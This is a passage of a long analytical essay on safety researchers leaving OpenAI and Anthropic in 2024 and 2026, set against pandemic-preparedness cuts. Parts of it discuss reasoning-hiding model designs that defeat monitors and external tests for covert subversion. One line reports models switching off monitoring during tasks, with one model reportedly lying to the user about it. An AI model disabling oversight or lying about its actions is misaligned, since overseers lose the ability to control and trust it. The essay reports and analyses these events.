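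Rosie Campbell, who had worked on tests of dangerous capabilities and on the governance of AI agents, left OpenAI at the end of 2024. She testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI had offered members of the closed teams other jobs but that she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI won. The verdict concerned Musk's claims against the company, so it doesn't settle whether closing the teams made OpenAI's products less safe.

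Steven Adler, another safety researcher, also left late that year. The company had closed the team because its leader left, and closing it led more people to leave. Offering the remaining staff other jobs keeps only those who care more about the employer than about the subject, and many safety researchers had joined for the subject.

Brundage stayed in the field, founding a non-profit that argues for independent audits of AI companies and leading the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. He had expected to lose access to some information about the newest systems, but thought that enough was public to make the case for urgency. He also expected policymakers to take his warnings more seriously once he no longer worked for a company that might benefit from hype. His advisory role inside OpenAI was harder to replace, because it depended on executives and directors who knew him and had asked for his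 opinion.

### Did the departures move safety work or weaken it?

On the optimistic reading, the departures moved researchers to where they could do more. Anthropic gave Olah, Leike and others money, computing power and an employer that wanted their work. Its safety programme became larger than the one they had left, while OpenAI carried on with its own. Having researchers at both companies also made it possible for each to test the other's public models for misbehaviour and publish the results, as they did in the summer of 2025.

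The pessimistic reading is that OpenAI lost the people most likely to slow it down, and that those who left created another company with a reason to hurry. Salib (2024) argues the first point in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*. He says OpenAI was probably the best place in the world to work on alignment, because it had the best models and huge resources, so people who believed that AI might kill everyone would leave only if the company had abandoned the work. He rejects the possibility that safety research had become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on capabilities.

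According to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*, Leike wrote that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place for this research. But Salib's argument is weaker than it looks, because six days after Salib's article appeared, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic. A researcher with a good alternative may leave over a modest difference in support. Leike's resignation is therefore strong evidence that he expected better conditions elsewhere, but weaker evidence that OpenAI had given up on safety. Kahn's reports about computing power are better evidence because they describe what the company did.

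One view is that little of value was lost. The Decoder quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought groups convinced that a catastrophe is approaching become more extreme until their employer pushes them aside. On this account, OpenAI's managers had realised the danger was further away than the team believed. But Schulman, who took over from Leike, thought AGI might be only a few years away, so the company had not replaced Leike with a sceptic.

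Whether the departures fueled the race between AI companies is harder to settle. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but used it for research instead of releasing it, partly to avoid speeding up competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, so it is hard to blame the people who left for starting the race. But by March 2024 Anthropic was claiming that its new model beat GPT-4 on most common tests, and the company, which had planned to focus less on products, had become one of OpenAI's main commercial rivals.

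Competition would have grown without Anthropic, though perhaps more slowly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled those of the American labs at a much lower reported cost. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Altman responded by saying he would bring forward some of OpenAI's releases. The article also covers the resignation of Adler, who argued that a responsible lab can't escape competitive pressure alone, because others may cut corners to catch up. If he is right, a lab founded by safety researchers will face the same pressure as the one they left.

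There are signs that OpenAI became less cautious after 2024. It spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, but the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine newer models. That month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The head of its Preparedness team had changed twice in under a year.

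But these changes came after the departures and were not necessarily caused by them. Google had no similar exodus of safety researchers, yet in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation, so competition may have been making several labs less cautious at once. To separate the two causes, researchers would need the same measures for several companies over several years, such as the time between the end of training and release, the number of releases that safety staff delayed, and the share of computing power that went to safety work. If OpenAI's figures fell further than Google's after May 2024, the departures would be a likely cause, but if both fell by similar amounts, competition would be the better explanation.

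A second test would be whether OpenAI uses methods that its former researchers develop at Anthropic. If it does, OpenAI lost little when they left. Published papers make this possible, but companies keep many details of training secret, so outsiders can't easily tell which methods a model's developers used.

The available evidence suggests that the departures affected research and influence differently. Most of the research continued. Work on learning from human feedback went on at OpenAI after 2021, while work on weak-to-strong generalisation and tests on deliberately misaligned models went on at Anthropic after 2024. The main exceptions were interpretability at OpenAI, which took about two years to recover, and the large experiments that the Superalignment team never had the computing power to run.

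The people who left OpenAI lost their influence over its decisions. Leike can now argue for more safety research at Anthropic, but he has no say in when OpenAI releases a model, and neither do Sutskever or the directors who left the board in 2023. Goldman reported that OpenAI had set up a safety and security committee and added Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board. OpenAI doesn't publish the decisions that would show whether they have as much influence as the people they replaced.

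It is also unclear how much influence the safety researchers had before they left. The board's attempt to remove Altman failed when Sutskever was a director and the Superalignment team was at full strength. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that the board approached Amodei during the crisis, but Anthropic stayed independent. If more than 700 employees were ready to leave with Altman, a few dozen more safety researchers there would probably not have changed the result. They might have mattered more in smaller decisions, such as whether to extend a test by a week.

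## The resignations and dismissals of 2026

In 2024 OpenAI closed safety teams after their leaders resigned. In 2026 people mostly left one at a time, from Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and several departures became international news. The attention each departure received had little to do with how much alignment research the person had done.

### Who left, and what work they did

The first two departures came in the same week of February. Mrinank Sharma did safeguards research at Anthropic, working to stop people from misusing its models. Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT. In *AI safety shake-up*, Barrett (2026) described those who left that week as researchers who built safety guardrails, which fits Sharma better than Hitzig.

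OpenAI lost other senior people over the summer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* lists three. Johannes Heidecke, who led the Safety Systems team, announced in July that he was leaving. Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, left after less than a year. Joshua Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, also reportedly left.

| When | Who | Employer | Work |
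|---|---|---|---|
| February | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Safeguards research |
| February | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | Economic and policy research |
| July | Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI | Head of Safety Systems |
| Summer | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI | Chief futurist |
| Summer | Chloé Bakalar | OpenAI | Head of ethics |
| September | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | Pretraining |
| October | Tomek Korbak | OpenAI | Monitoring; technical contact for METR |
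| October | Mikita Balesni | OpenAI | Monitoring; cooperation between companies |
| October | Jasmine Wang | OpenAI | Programme manager, safety team |
| October | David Robinson | OpenAI | Safety reports |
| December | Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic | Published a letter months after leaving |

Coxon's resignation was probably the most famous. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that he had spent three years working on how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It is capabilities research, so his departure took nobody away from alignment. Zarkesh's letter is misleading in another way, because Anthropic had lost Zarkesh's work months before the public heard about it.

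The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team early in the year was also a smaller loss to research than the team's name suggests. Altman created the team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer, whereas alignment research tries to make models do what their developers intend. Achiam became chief futurist when the team closed and had reportedly left OpenAI by the end of the summer.

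Of the eleven people in the table, only Sharma, Heidecke, Korbak and Balesni clearly did or led technical safety work. Four people are less than 1% of the 604 that McAleese counted in 2025, and a field growing at 21% a year adds that many in about two weeks, though new recruits can't immediately do the work of a head of Safety Systems. Three of the four worked at OpenAI, so the loss was uneven.

A list like this misses people who leave quietly. The labs don't publish how many safety staff they have, or how many leave. If a researcher with rare skills moved to a capabilities team without posting about it, the field might lose more than it did when Coxon resigned.

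### How OpenAI came to dismiss three safety researchers

The October dismissals grew out of a dispute about whether people will still be able to read AI models' reasoning. Korbak and Balesni had argued since 2025 that developers should protect this ability, because a monitor that reads the reasoning can often catch misconduct.

Whether monitors can keep reading models' reasoning depends on how companies build the models. Today's reasoning models write down many of the intermediate steps of a long problem, because text is the main thing they carry from one step to the next. A different design could let a model pass its internal activations forward instead and work through many steps without writing anything. Researchers call this opaque recurrence, or "neuralese". It could make models more capable but would leave a monitor with much less to read.

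*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what happened next. Over the summer, people at several AI companies discussed designs of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in a company chat channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

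By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from the copy he sent to Greenblatt.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry. METR then hired Greenblatt on contract to help it read the agents' logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal chat and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

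On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused, but also worried about an industry race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak.

Security staff called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked these three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. About a week later, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them.

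### The two accounts

The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, and a week later the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. The Indian Express (2026) and Financial Express quote their posts and the letter at length.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, as the researcher tells it | Researcher's reply |
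|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, and his use of unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are basic security practice |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and she reported opening a sensitive message by mistake |

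All three researchers OpenAI fired deny leaking to The Information, and so does Greenblatt. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. Balesni wrote on X that the three were "fired for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as ...", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

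OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information, and "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The company told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details.

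A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the mailbox. That makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong, unless OpenAI objects to something she did with the email.

OpenAI had reason to investigate, because somebody had apparently told a reporter about one of its most valuable secrets, and a company can't check messages that have disappeared. But the public evidence doesn't show that any of the three passed on a secret. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private. The researchers' privacy is a weak reason for silence, since they have already made much of their side public, but the company may also be protecting trade secrets or its legal position.

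The case for retaliation is incomplete too, because dissent alone doesn't explain why OpenAI fired these three. The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports the letter's claim that almost 400 OpenAI staff had backed a July petition asking the whole industry to slow down. Korbak and Balesni stood out for their regular contact with outsiders, but that fits both accounts, because the researchers saw it as part of their jobs and OpenAI saw it as a security risk.

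A third possibility is that neither side acted in bad faith. The researchers wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along. If so, Korbak could have believed he was following the rules while the security team believed he was breaking them. Balesni later said that part of him wished the explanation was a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people after a difficult summer. The third possibility needs the fewest assumptions, but outsiders cannot assess OpenAI's claim of a further breach of trust.

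Employees had reason to become more cautious whichever account is true. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected critical comments from several former OpenAI employees in his newsletter, thezvi, and noted that current employees had said nothing. Their silence is weak evidence of fear, because a company lawyer would advise it anyway. Korbak's report that former colleagues told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties is stronger evidence, though he is not neutral.

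The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* lists the three main recommendations:

- keep the promise to place outside auditors inside the company
- preserve the ability to monitor frontier models
- maintain open discussion between its safety researchers and the rest of the field

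OpenAI said it agreed with them, but Mowshowitz pointed out that the company would probably have said so even if it did not mean it.

### The staff who link labs to outside evaluators

Headcounts understate what OpenAI lost when it dismissed Korbak. The few outside evaluators depend on the developer's help to study an unreleased model. Their contact inside the lab tells them which logs exist, explains what an odd entry means and finds the engineer who built the system. The contact can also argue against managers who want to narrow the inquiry. One employee in this role can make dozens of outside researchers more useful.

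Other staff matter for similar reasons. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An outsider who doesn't know that a test failed can't ask to see the results.

OpenAI could quickly appoint another contact, but the new person would have to win the evaluators' trust and learn how to explain the company's systems to them. The successor would also know that a security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building, and would probably check with a lawyer before answering some questions that Korbak would have answered at once.

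OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly who took over Korbak's work. Lama Ahmad, its frontier assurances lead, spoke for the company's new programme with outside groups in November, so OpenAI still had an official responsible for such partnerships. It is unclear whether she or anyone else now does the technical part of his job.

Balesni's role may be even harder to fill. An agreement to keep models' reasoning readable needs several companies, because a company that gave up a more powerful design alone could fall behind its rivals. OpenAI's research leaders accept that it requires an industry-wide commitment. But to negotiate a limit on certain designs, researchers from different companies have to discuss them, and they are what each company most wants to keep secret.

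The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In October Anthropic announced that it would give METR's staff "employee-like access", with office space, hardware and internal tools. It told its employees to share information with them, except for model architectures and some other topics that it thought were especially likely to leak. So METR will see much of how Anthropic works but may not learn the next model's architecture, which it would need to judge whether that model's thinking will stay readable.

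This work is still needed. OpenAI has since disclosed two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems during a task, and in one case Astra reportedly lied to the user about it.

### Outside assessors move in

The three researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, the company signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

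| Assessor | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| Goodfire | Study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and test its monitors |
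| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can receive source code, training data and versions of models saved during training, depending on the task. This is far more than the black-box access outside evaluators usually had at the start of the year. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is examining.

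Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They will test four claims:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them
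- a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it

The last of these is close to the question Korbak and Balesni worked on. Balesni learned the work at Apollo before he joined OpenAI, so part of it has gone back to Apollo.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months on one company. That is twice as many people as OpenAI dismissed, but they come from the same small field. McAleese counted 19 technical staff at Apollo in 2025. If Apollo is still about that size, the work will occupy nearly a third of its technical staff, and other labs will get less of their time.

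The access also falls short of the "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems that Altman promised outside evaluators in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team may speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the internal chat system.

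OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so. This keeps readers from being misled, but an employee who wants to report a problem quietly has little protection.

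Some of these limits may have had nothing to do with the dismissals. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 September that OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessors, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. OpenAI was therefore planning controlled access before it fired anyone. Still, Korbak had argued inside the company for wider access during METR's first investigation, and he could no longer do so when OpenAI settled the terms of the next ones.

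Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back." Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of that promise, but he welcomes it because OpenAI started it voluntarily and he considers all four organisations credible. He is less sure about Goodfire's role, which looks to him like contract work for OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

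The dismissals also brought political pressure. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

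Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of leaking the company's secrets, has meanwhile joined METR, one of the four organisations OpenAI has invited in.

### Should researchers stay or quit?

These events revived an old argument among people who worry about AI and work for the companies that build it. Some critics say that such people should quit, because their skills speed up development and their presence makes the companies look responsible. Others think they should stay, because their replacements would care less about safety, or the company could relabel ordinary training work as alignment. A third group thinks a resignation is most useful when it is public, because it can change policy. Coxon's resignation on 7 September is a rough test of all three views.

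His departure did not visibly slow anybody down. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had started training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Both companies paused some training that summer and autumn, but in response to break-ins by their own agents. One researcher among thousands could hardly affect the pace. The argument that leaving slows development is more plausible for large groups. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for ways to slow automated AI development, and Wang guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of all staff at those companies. In 2023, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, they got their chief executive back within days. The signatories of the July letter did not threaten to resign together, though such a threat might also have had some effect.

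Events in September also weakened the claim that staff provide cover for their employer. Two senior Anthropic researchers backed Coxon in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan notes that their support set this resignation apart from earlier ones. If Hubinger and Marks had already left, their warnings would have carried less authority. However, Anthropic could cite their openness as evidence of a healthy culture while continuing to build the systems they fear.

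How much a replacement's views matter depends on the job. Anthropic can presumably find another pretraining researcher, and if that person worries less than Coxon did, the resulting model will probably be much the same. Korbak's views mattered a great deal in his job, because he had pushed for METR to see more and a successor might not. But he could do so only while OpenAI employed him. After the dismissals, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, warned staff at every lab that a company can fire them at any moment and break its promises about how it will use their research.

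Companies also use the argument about replacements to justify themselves. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they believe no rival would act as responsibly. If every company believes its competitors are worse, none has a reason to stop.

The worry about relabelling is difficult to test, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. In September Altman told reporters that OpenAI was investing more in safety, alignment and monitoring, and that this would allow it to "progress model capability a lot". He may be right, but the same spending can then easily count as both safety and capability work. Goodfire's assignment includes debugging training runs, which could catch dangerous behaviour or just produce a better product. OpenAI has also been moving safety staff closer to the engineers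 who build its models, which may help them spot faults earlier but will make it harder for outsiders to tell how much safety work remains. A researcher who stays can notice when work labelled as safety no longer is, but that is useful only if she feels free to say so.

The events of September are the strongest evidence that a public exit can change policy. Within five days of Coxon's post, Anthropic had pledged to admit independent evaluators, and Altman had promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing frontier research. Later that month, several technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included independent assessments of their safety controls.

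But pressure from the July letter and from Congress had been building for weeks before Coxon resigned. Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to Altman on 10 August about the incidents and later called his 31 August reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the agents' logs. METR's report on the break-in appeared in late August, and Coxon, who described it as a "holy s—" moment, resigned within days. Perhaps he brought forward by a few weeks pledges the companies would have made anyway. The February resignations, which came before the break-in, seem to have produced no comparable pledges.

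This suggests that a resignation has the most effect when it explains an existing scandal. METR could investigate that scandal because OpenAI let it in and assigned Korbak to work with it, so people who had stayed supplied much of the evidence that made Coxon's exit persuasive. The promises that followed also needed insiders to carry them out. Less than three weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had argued for giving METR more access. By mid-November, "employee-like access" for Apollo's team meant a list of approved people to talk to.

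## Pandemic preparedness: coronavirus research before 2020 and the American cuts of 2025

It is too early to tell what was lost through the departures of 2026, because most of the dangers that alignment researchers study have not happened yet. Pandemic preparedness is a useful comparison because some of the dangers it addresses have already happened. A small number of scientists kept studying coronaviruses after most of the world had lost interest, and drug companies used their results in the Covid-19 vaccines of 2020. In 2025 the US government cut much of its preparedness work, and a year later the Democratic Republic of the Congo had the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record.

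### Coronavirus research between SARS and Covid-19

Before 2003, few scientists had a reason to study coronaviruses, because those known to infect people caused only mild illness (*Analysis of knowledge bases and research hotspots of coronavirus*). Then SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) spread from China and killed more than 770 people, and the number of papers jumped. A second deadly coronavirus disease, MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), appeared in 2012 and attracted more research. Klingelhöfer, Braun and colleagues (2020), in *Coronavirus*, found that publications fell after these outbreaks, which is unusual because most subjects grow along with science as a whole.

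According to *Scientometric trends for coronaviruses and other emerging viral infections*, interest in a new disease normally rises with an outbreak and drops sharply once it subsides. The World Health Organization (WHO) listed SARS and MERS as priority diseases in 2017 and 2018, but research on them did not grow relative to research on other diseases.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, estimated in early 2020 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had spent nearly $700 million on coronaviruses since SARS, or about $40 million a year. In 2020 and 2021 the NIH awarded $4.2 billion in Covid-19 grants, about 50 times as much per year, according to *Analysis of National Institutes of Health Funding for the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Infectious disease research as a whole had not been as short of money as coronavirus research. From 2000 to 2017,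 HIV received $42.1 billion and Ebola $1.2 billion, according to *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries*.

### Two prolines

A coronavirus enters a cell using its spike, a protein that sticks out from its surface. The spike starts out folded, a little like a loaded spring. When it attaches to a cell, it opens and pulls the virus and the cell together. The most useful antibodies recognise the folded spike, because that is its shape before the virus infects a cell. A vaccine should therefore show the body folded spikes. But *Structure-based design of prefusion-stabilized SARS-CoV-2 spikes* (Hsieh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2020) notes that the natural spike is unstable and hard to manufacture.

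A protein is a chain of amino acids, and proline is the stiffest of them. To keep the spike folded, Jason McLellan, then at Dartmouth College, Barney Graham of the NIH and their colleagues replaced two neighbouring amino acids with prolines, close to the point where the chain has to straighten for the spike to open. The stiffer chain resists straightening. McLellan and Graham had already managed something similar with RSV, a common lung virus. According to *Proscan*, a paper on designing proteins with proline, researchers showed in 2017 that the change worked on the spikes of MERS and other coronaviruses.

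In January 2020 Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus. The NIH and Moderna only had to find the two matching positions in its spike, and they settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. *Cavity-Filling Mutations as a Strategy to Stabilize Prefusion Viral Fusion Proteins* reports that the new virus's altered spike withstood temperatures about 10 °C higher than the unaltered one, and that cell cultures produced three to five times as much of it.

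Nearly all the approved vaccines that use the spike alone contain this change or an extension of it. The exception, according to *Stabilizing Prefusion SARS-CoV-2 Spike by Destabilizing the Postfusion Conformation*, is AstraZeneca's, which carries the natural spike in a chimpanzee virus. Vaccines made from the whole killed virus needed no spike design. So there would have been vaccines without the work of 2017. But the Oxford group behind AstraZeneca's vaccine had tested a MERS vaccine with the same carrier in volunteers in 2018, so it too had kept working on coronaviruses after interest faded.

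We can only guess how much time the two prolines saved. In 2020, Hsieh and colleagues, who included McLellan, tested 100 further designs and found 26 changes that helped. They combined the best into a version with six prolines, which cells produced about ten times as well as the earlier one, and published it in July. An experienced laboratory could probably have found the original change in a few months too. But it would have needed that experience before the pandemic began, and by April thousands of people a day were dying of Covid-19.

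### The SARS vaccine that nobody would pay to test

Peter Hotez and Maria Elena Bottazzi run a vaccine centre at Baylor College of Medicine and Texas Children's Hospital in Houston. By 2016, after about five years of work, they were ready to begin testing a SARS vaccine. Texas Monthly's *Inside the Frantic and Frustrating Race to Develop a COVID-19 Vaccine* (2020) reports that investors and grant-makers had moved on to MERS, Ebola and Zika. Hotez and Bottazzi put the vaccine in a freezer. Hotez told NBC, in remarks carried by KHOU, that they had "tried like heck" to find money for human trials.

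Accounts differ on how close the SARS vaccine was to being ready. PATH, a global health non-profit, described it as "ready and waiting" in *Could a vaccine candidate for SARS also prevent COVID-19?* Bottazzi called it "half-baked" in ABC13's *Potential coronavirus vaccine may be tucked away in Houston freezer, researchers say*, because it had never reached the toxicology tests that come before human trials. In 2020 Baylor College of Medicine thought a first trial might start that autumn, at least five months after Moderna's. The vaccine was also for a different virus, and nobody knew if it would protect against the new one. So funding in 2016 probably wouldn't have led to an early Covid-19 vaccine, though doctors would have learned from a completed safety trial how people react to a vaccine of this kind.

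The group's know-how turned out to be more useful than the frozen vaccine. Bottazzi said that by copying the SARS procedures her team might develop a Covid-19 vaccine in 12 to 18 months instead of about four years. India authorised the resulting vaccine, Corbevax, at the end of 2021. Hotez and Bottazzi had kept a laboratory working on other diseases, so people who remembered how they had made the SARS vaccine were still there to make Corbevax.

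Know-how doesn't become a product unless somebody pays for the last steps of development. MERS, the disease for which scientists first tried the two prolines, still had no approved vaccine in 2026. The disease had killed 947 people by then, according to *A stabilized MERS-CoV spike ferritin nanoparticle vaccine*, and two of the nine patients reported in Saudi Arabia in 2025 died.

### Two withdrawals before Covid-19

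After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016, the Obama White House created a directorate for outbreaks on the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, merged it into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction. Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, who had run the outbreak directorate, left the same month, and Bolton did not replace him.

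Tim Morrison, who went on to run the merged directorate, argued that the merger kept the biodefence staff and removed duplication. Beth Cameron, who had led the original directorate, replied that the White House had lost the senior official whose whole job was to notice outbreaks early and make the agencies act. Nobody has measured the merger's effect on the American response to Covid-19, and it would be hard to separate from everything else that went wrong in early 2020. President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 and put Cameron back in charge. An office like this can reopen quickly if the people who know the work are willing to return, but the White House did not have it in 2020, when it was most needed.

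The second withdrawal was by the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the main American aid agency. From 2009 it paid about $200 million for PREDICT, a programme that tested wild animals, livestock and people in about 30 countries for unknown viruses. PREDICT found hundreds, including more than 100 coronaviruses, and trained thousands of local staff. USAID let it wind down in the autumn of 2019, weeks before the first known Covid-19 cases, then extended it briefly to help with the emergency. The agency said that the programme had reached the end of its planned funding and that a successor was on the way.

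A longer PREDICT probably would not have prevented the pandemic. Some virologists argued in 2018 that nobody can predict from a list of animal viruses which one will spread among people, and that the money would do more good if spent on detecting human cases faster. PREDICT never found the Covid-19 virus. Other critics feared that collecting dangerous viruses in the wild could start an outbreak, and USAID cancelled a $125 million follow-up, DEEP VZN, in 2023 amid such concerns. If these critics were right, ending the virus hunt was sensible, but the trained staff were still worth keeping.

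### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration cut preparedness work much more deeply, starting with foreign aid. In January 2025 it paused aid spending for a review and then cancelled about 83% of USAID's programmes. *The cost of blind spots* (Mirugwe, 2026) summarises the administration's stated aims as removing waste, concentrating on core national interests and making aid more accountable. By April 2026 the agency's workforce had fallen from about 13,600 to 241, according to figures from the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, in *Old threats anew*.

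Some of the work moved to the State Department, which took on 1,504 programmes and awards, according to its inspector general's *Evaluation of Department of State Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026). One of the department's bureaus now handles health security. *Unstable aid, unstable lives* criticises the move because it gave technical work to a more political body with fewer staff. The savings are also smaller than the list of cancelled programmes suggests. Closing down the awards will cost $19.2 billion, according to a notice to Congress reported in Devex's *Costs of Closing Down USAID* (2026), although part of that covers bills the agency already owed.

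The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created in 2022, lost almost all its staff. Gerald Parker, the biosecurity official the administration had in mind to lead it, resigned in July 2025. The law that created the office is still in force, so a later president could staff it again.

In April 2025 the administration announced about 2,400 job cuts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, nearly a fifth of its staff. In August it dismissed the director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. Several senior officials resigned in response, including Daniel Jernigan, who ran the centre responsible for Ebola. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that the agency had lost the public's trust and needed to return to its core work on infectious disease. *Making the FDA Great Again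 Requires Rebuilding America's Scientific Infrastructure*, a critical commentary, argues that the job losses weakened the national surveillance that other agencies rely on.

Kennedy's department also cut funding for messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines, the quickest technology in 2020. These vaccines carry genetic instructions that the body uses to make the spike, so a manufacturer can switch to a new virus by changing the instructions. In May 2025 the department cancelled awards to Moderna worth up to $766 million, mainly for vaccines against bird flu and other influenza strains that might cause a pandemic. In August it announced that it would end 22 more mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Kennedy said that these vaccines do not protect well against upper airway infections, and that he would fund types that stay more effective as viruses mutate.

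Critics replied that the Covid-19 vaccines had greatly reduced severe illness and deaths even when they didn't stop infection, and that no other type of vaccine can be ready as fast. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, later agreed to back part of the work, with up to $54 million towards Moderna's final trial of a bird flu vaccine. Only a flu pandemic would show whether losing the rest matters.

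### Did the cuts delay the discovery of the Ebola outbreak?

An outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, began in Uganda in January 2025. In *As Trump shuts down USAID missions, officials warn Ebola outbreak in Uganda will spread*, a US official told CBS News that the US aid pause had left too few people to trace patients' contacts and screen departing travellers. But more than 100 CDC staff were still working in the country, and the outbreak ended that April after 14 confirmed and probable cases.

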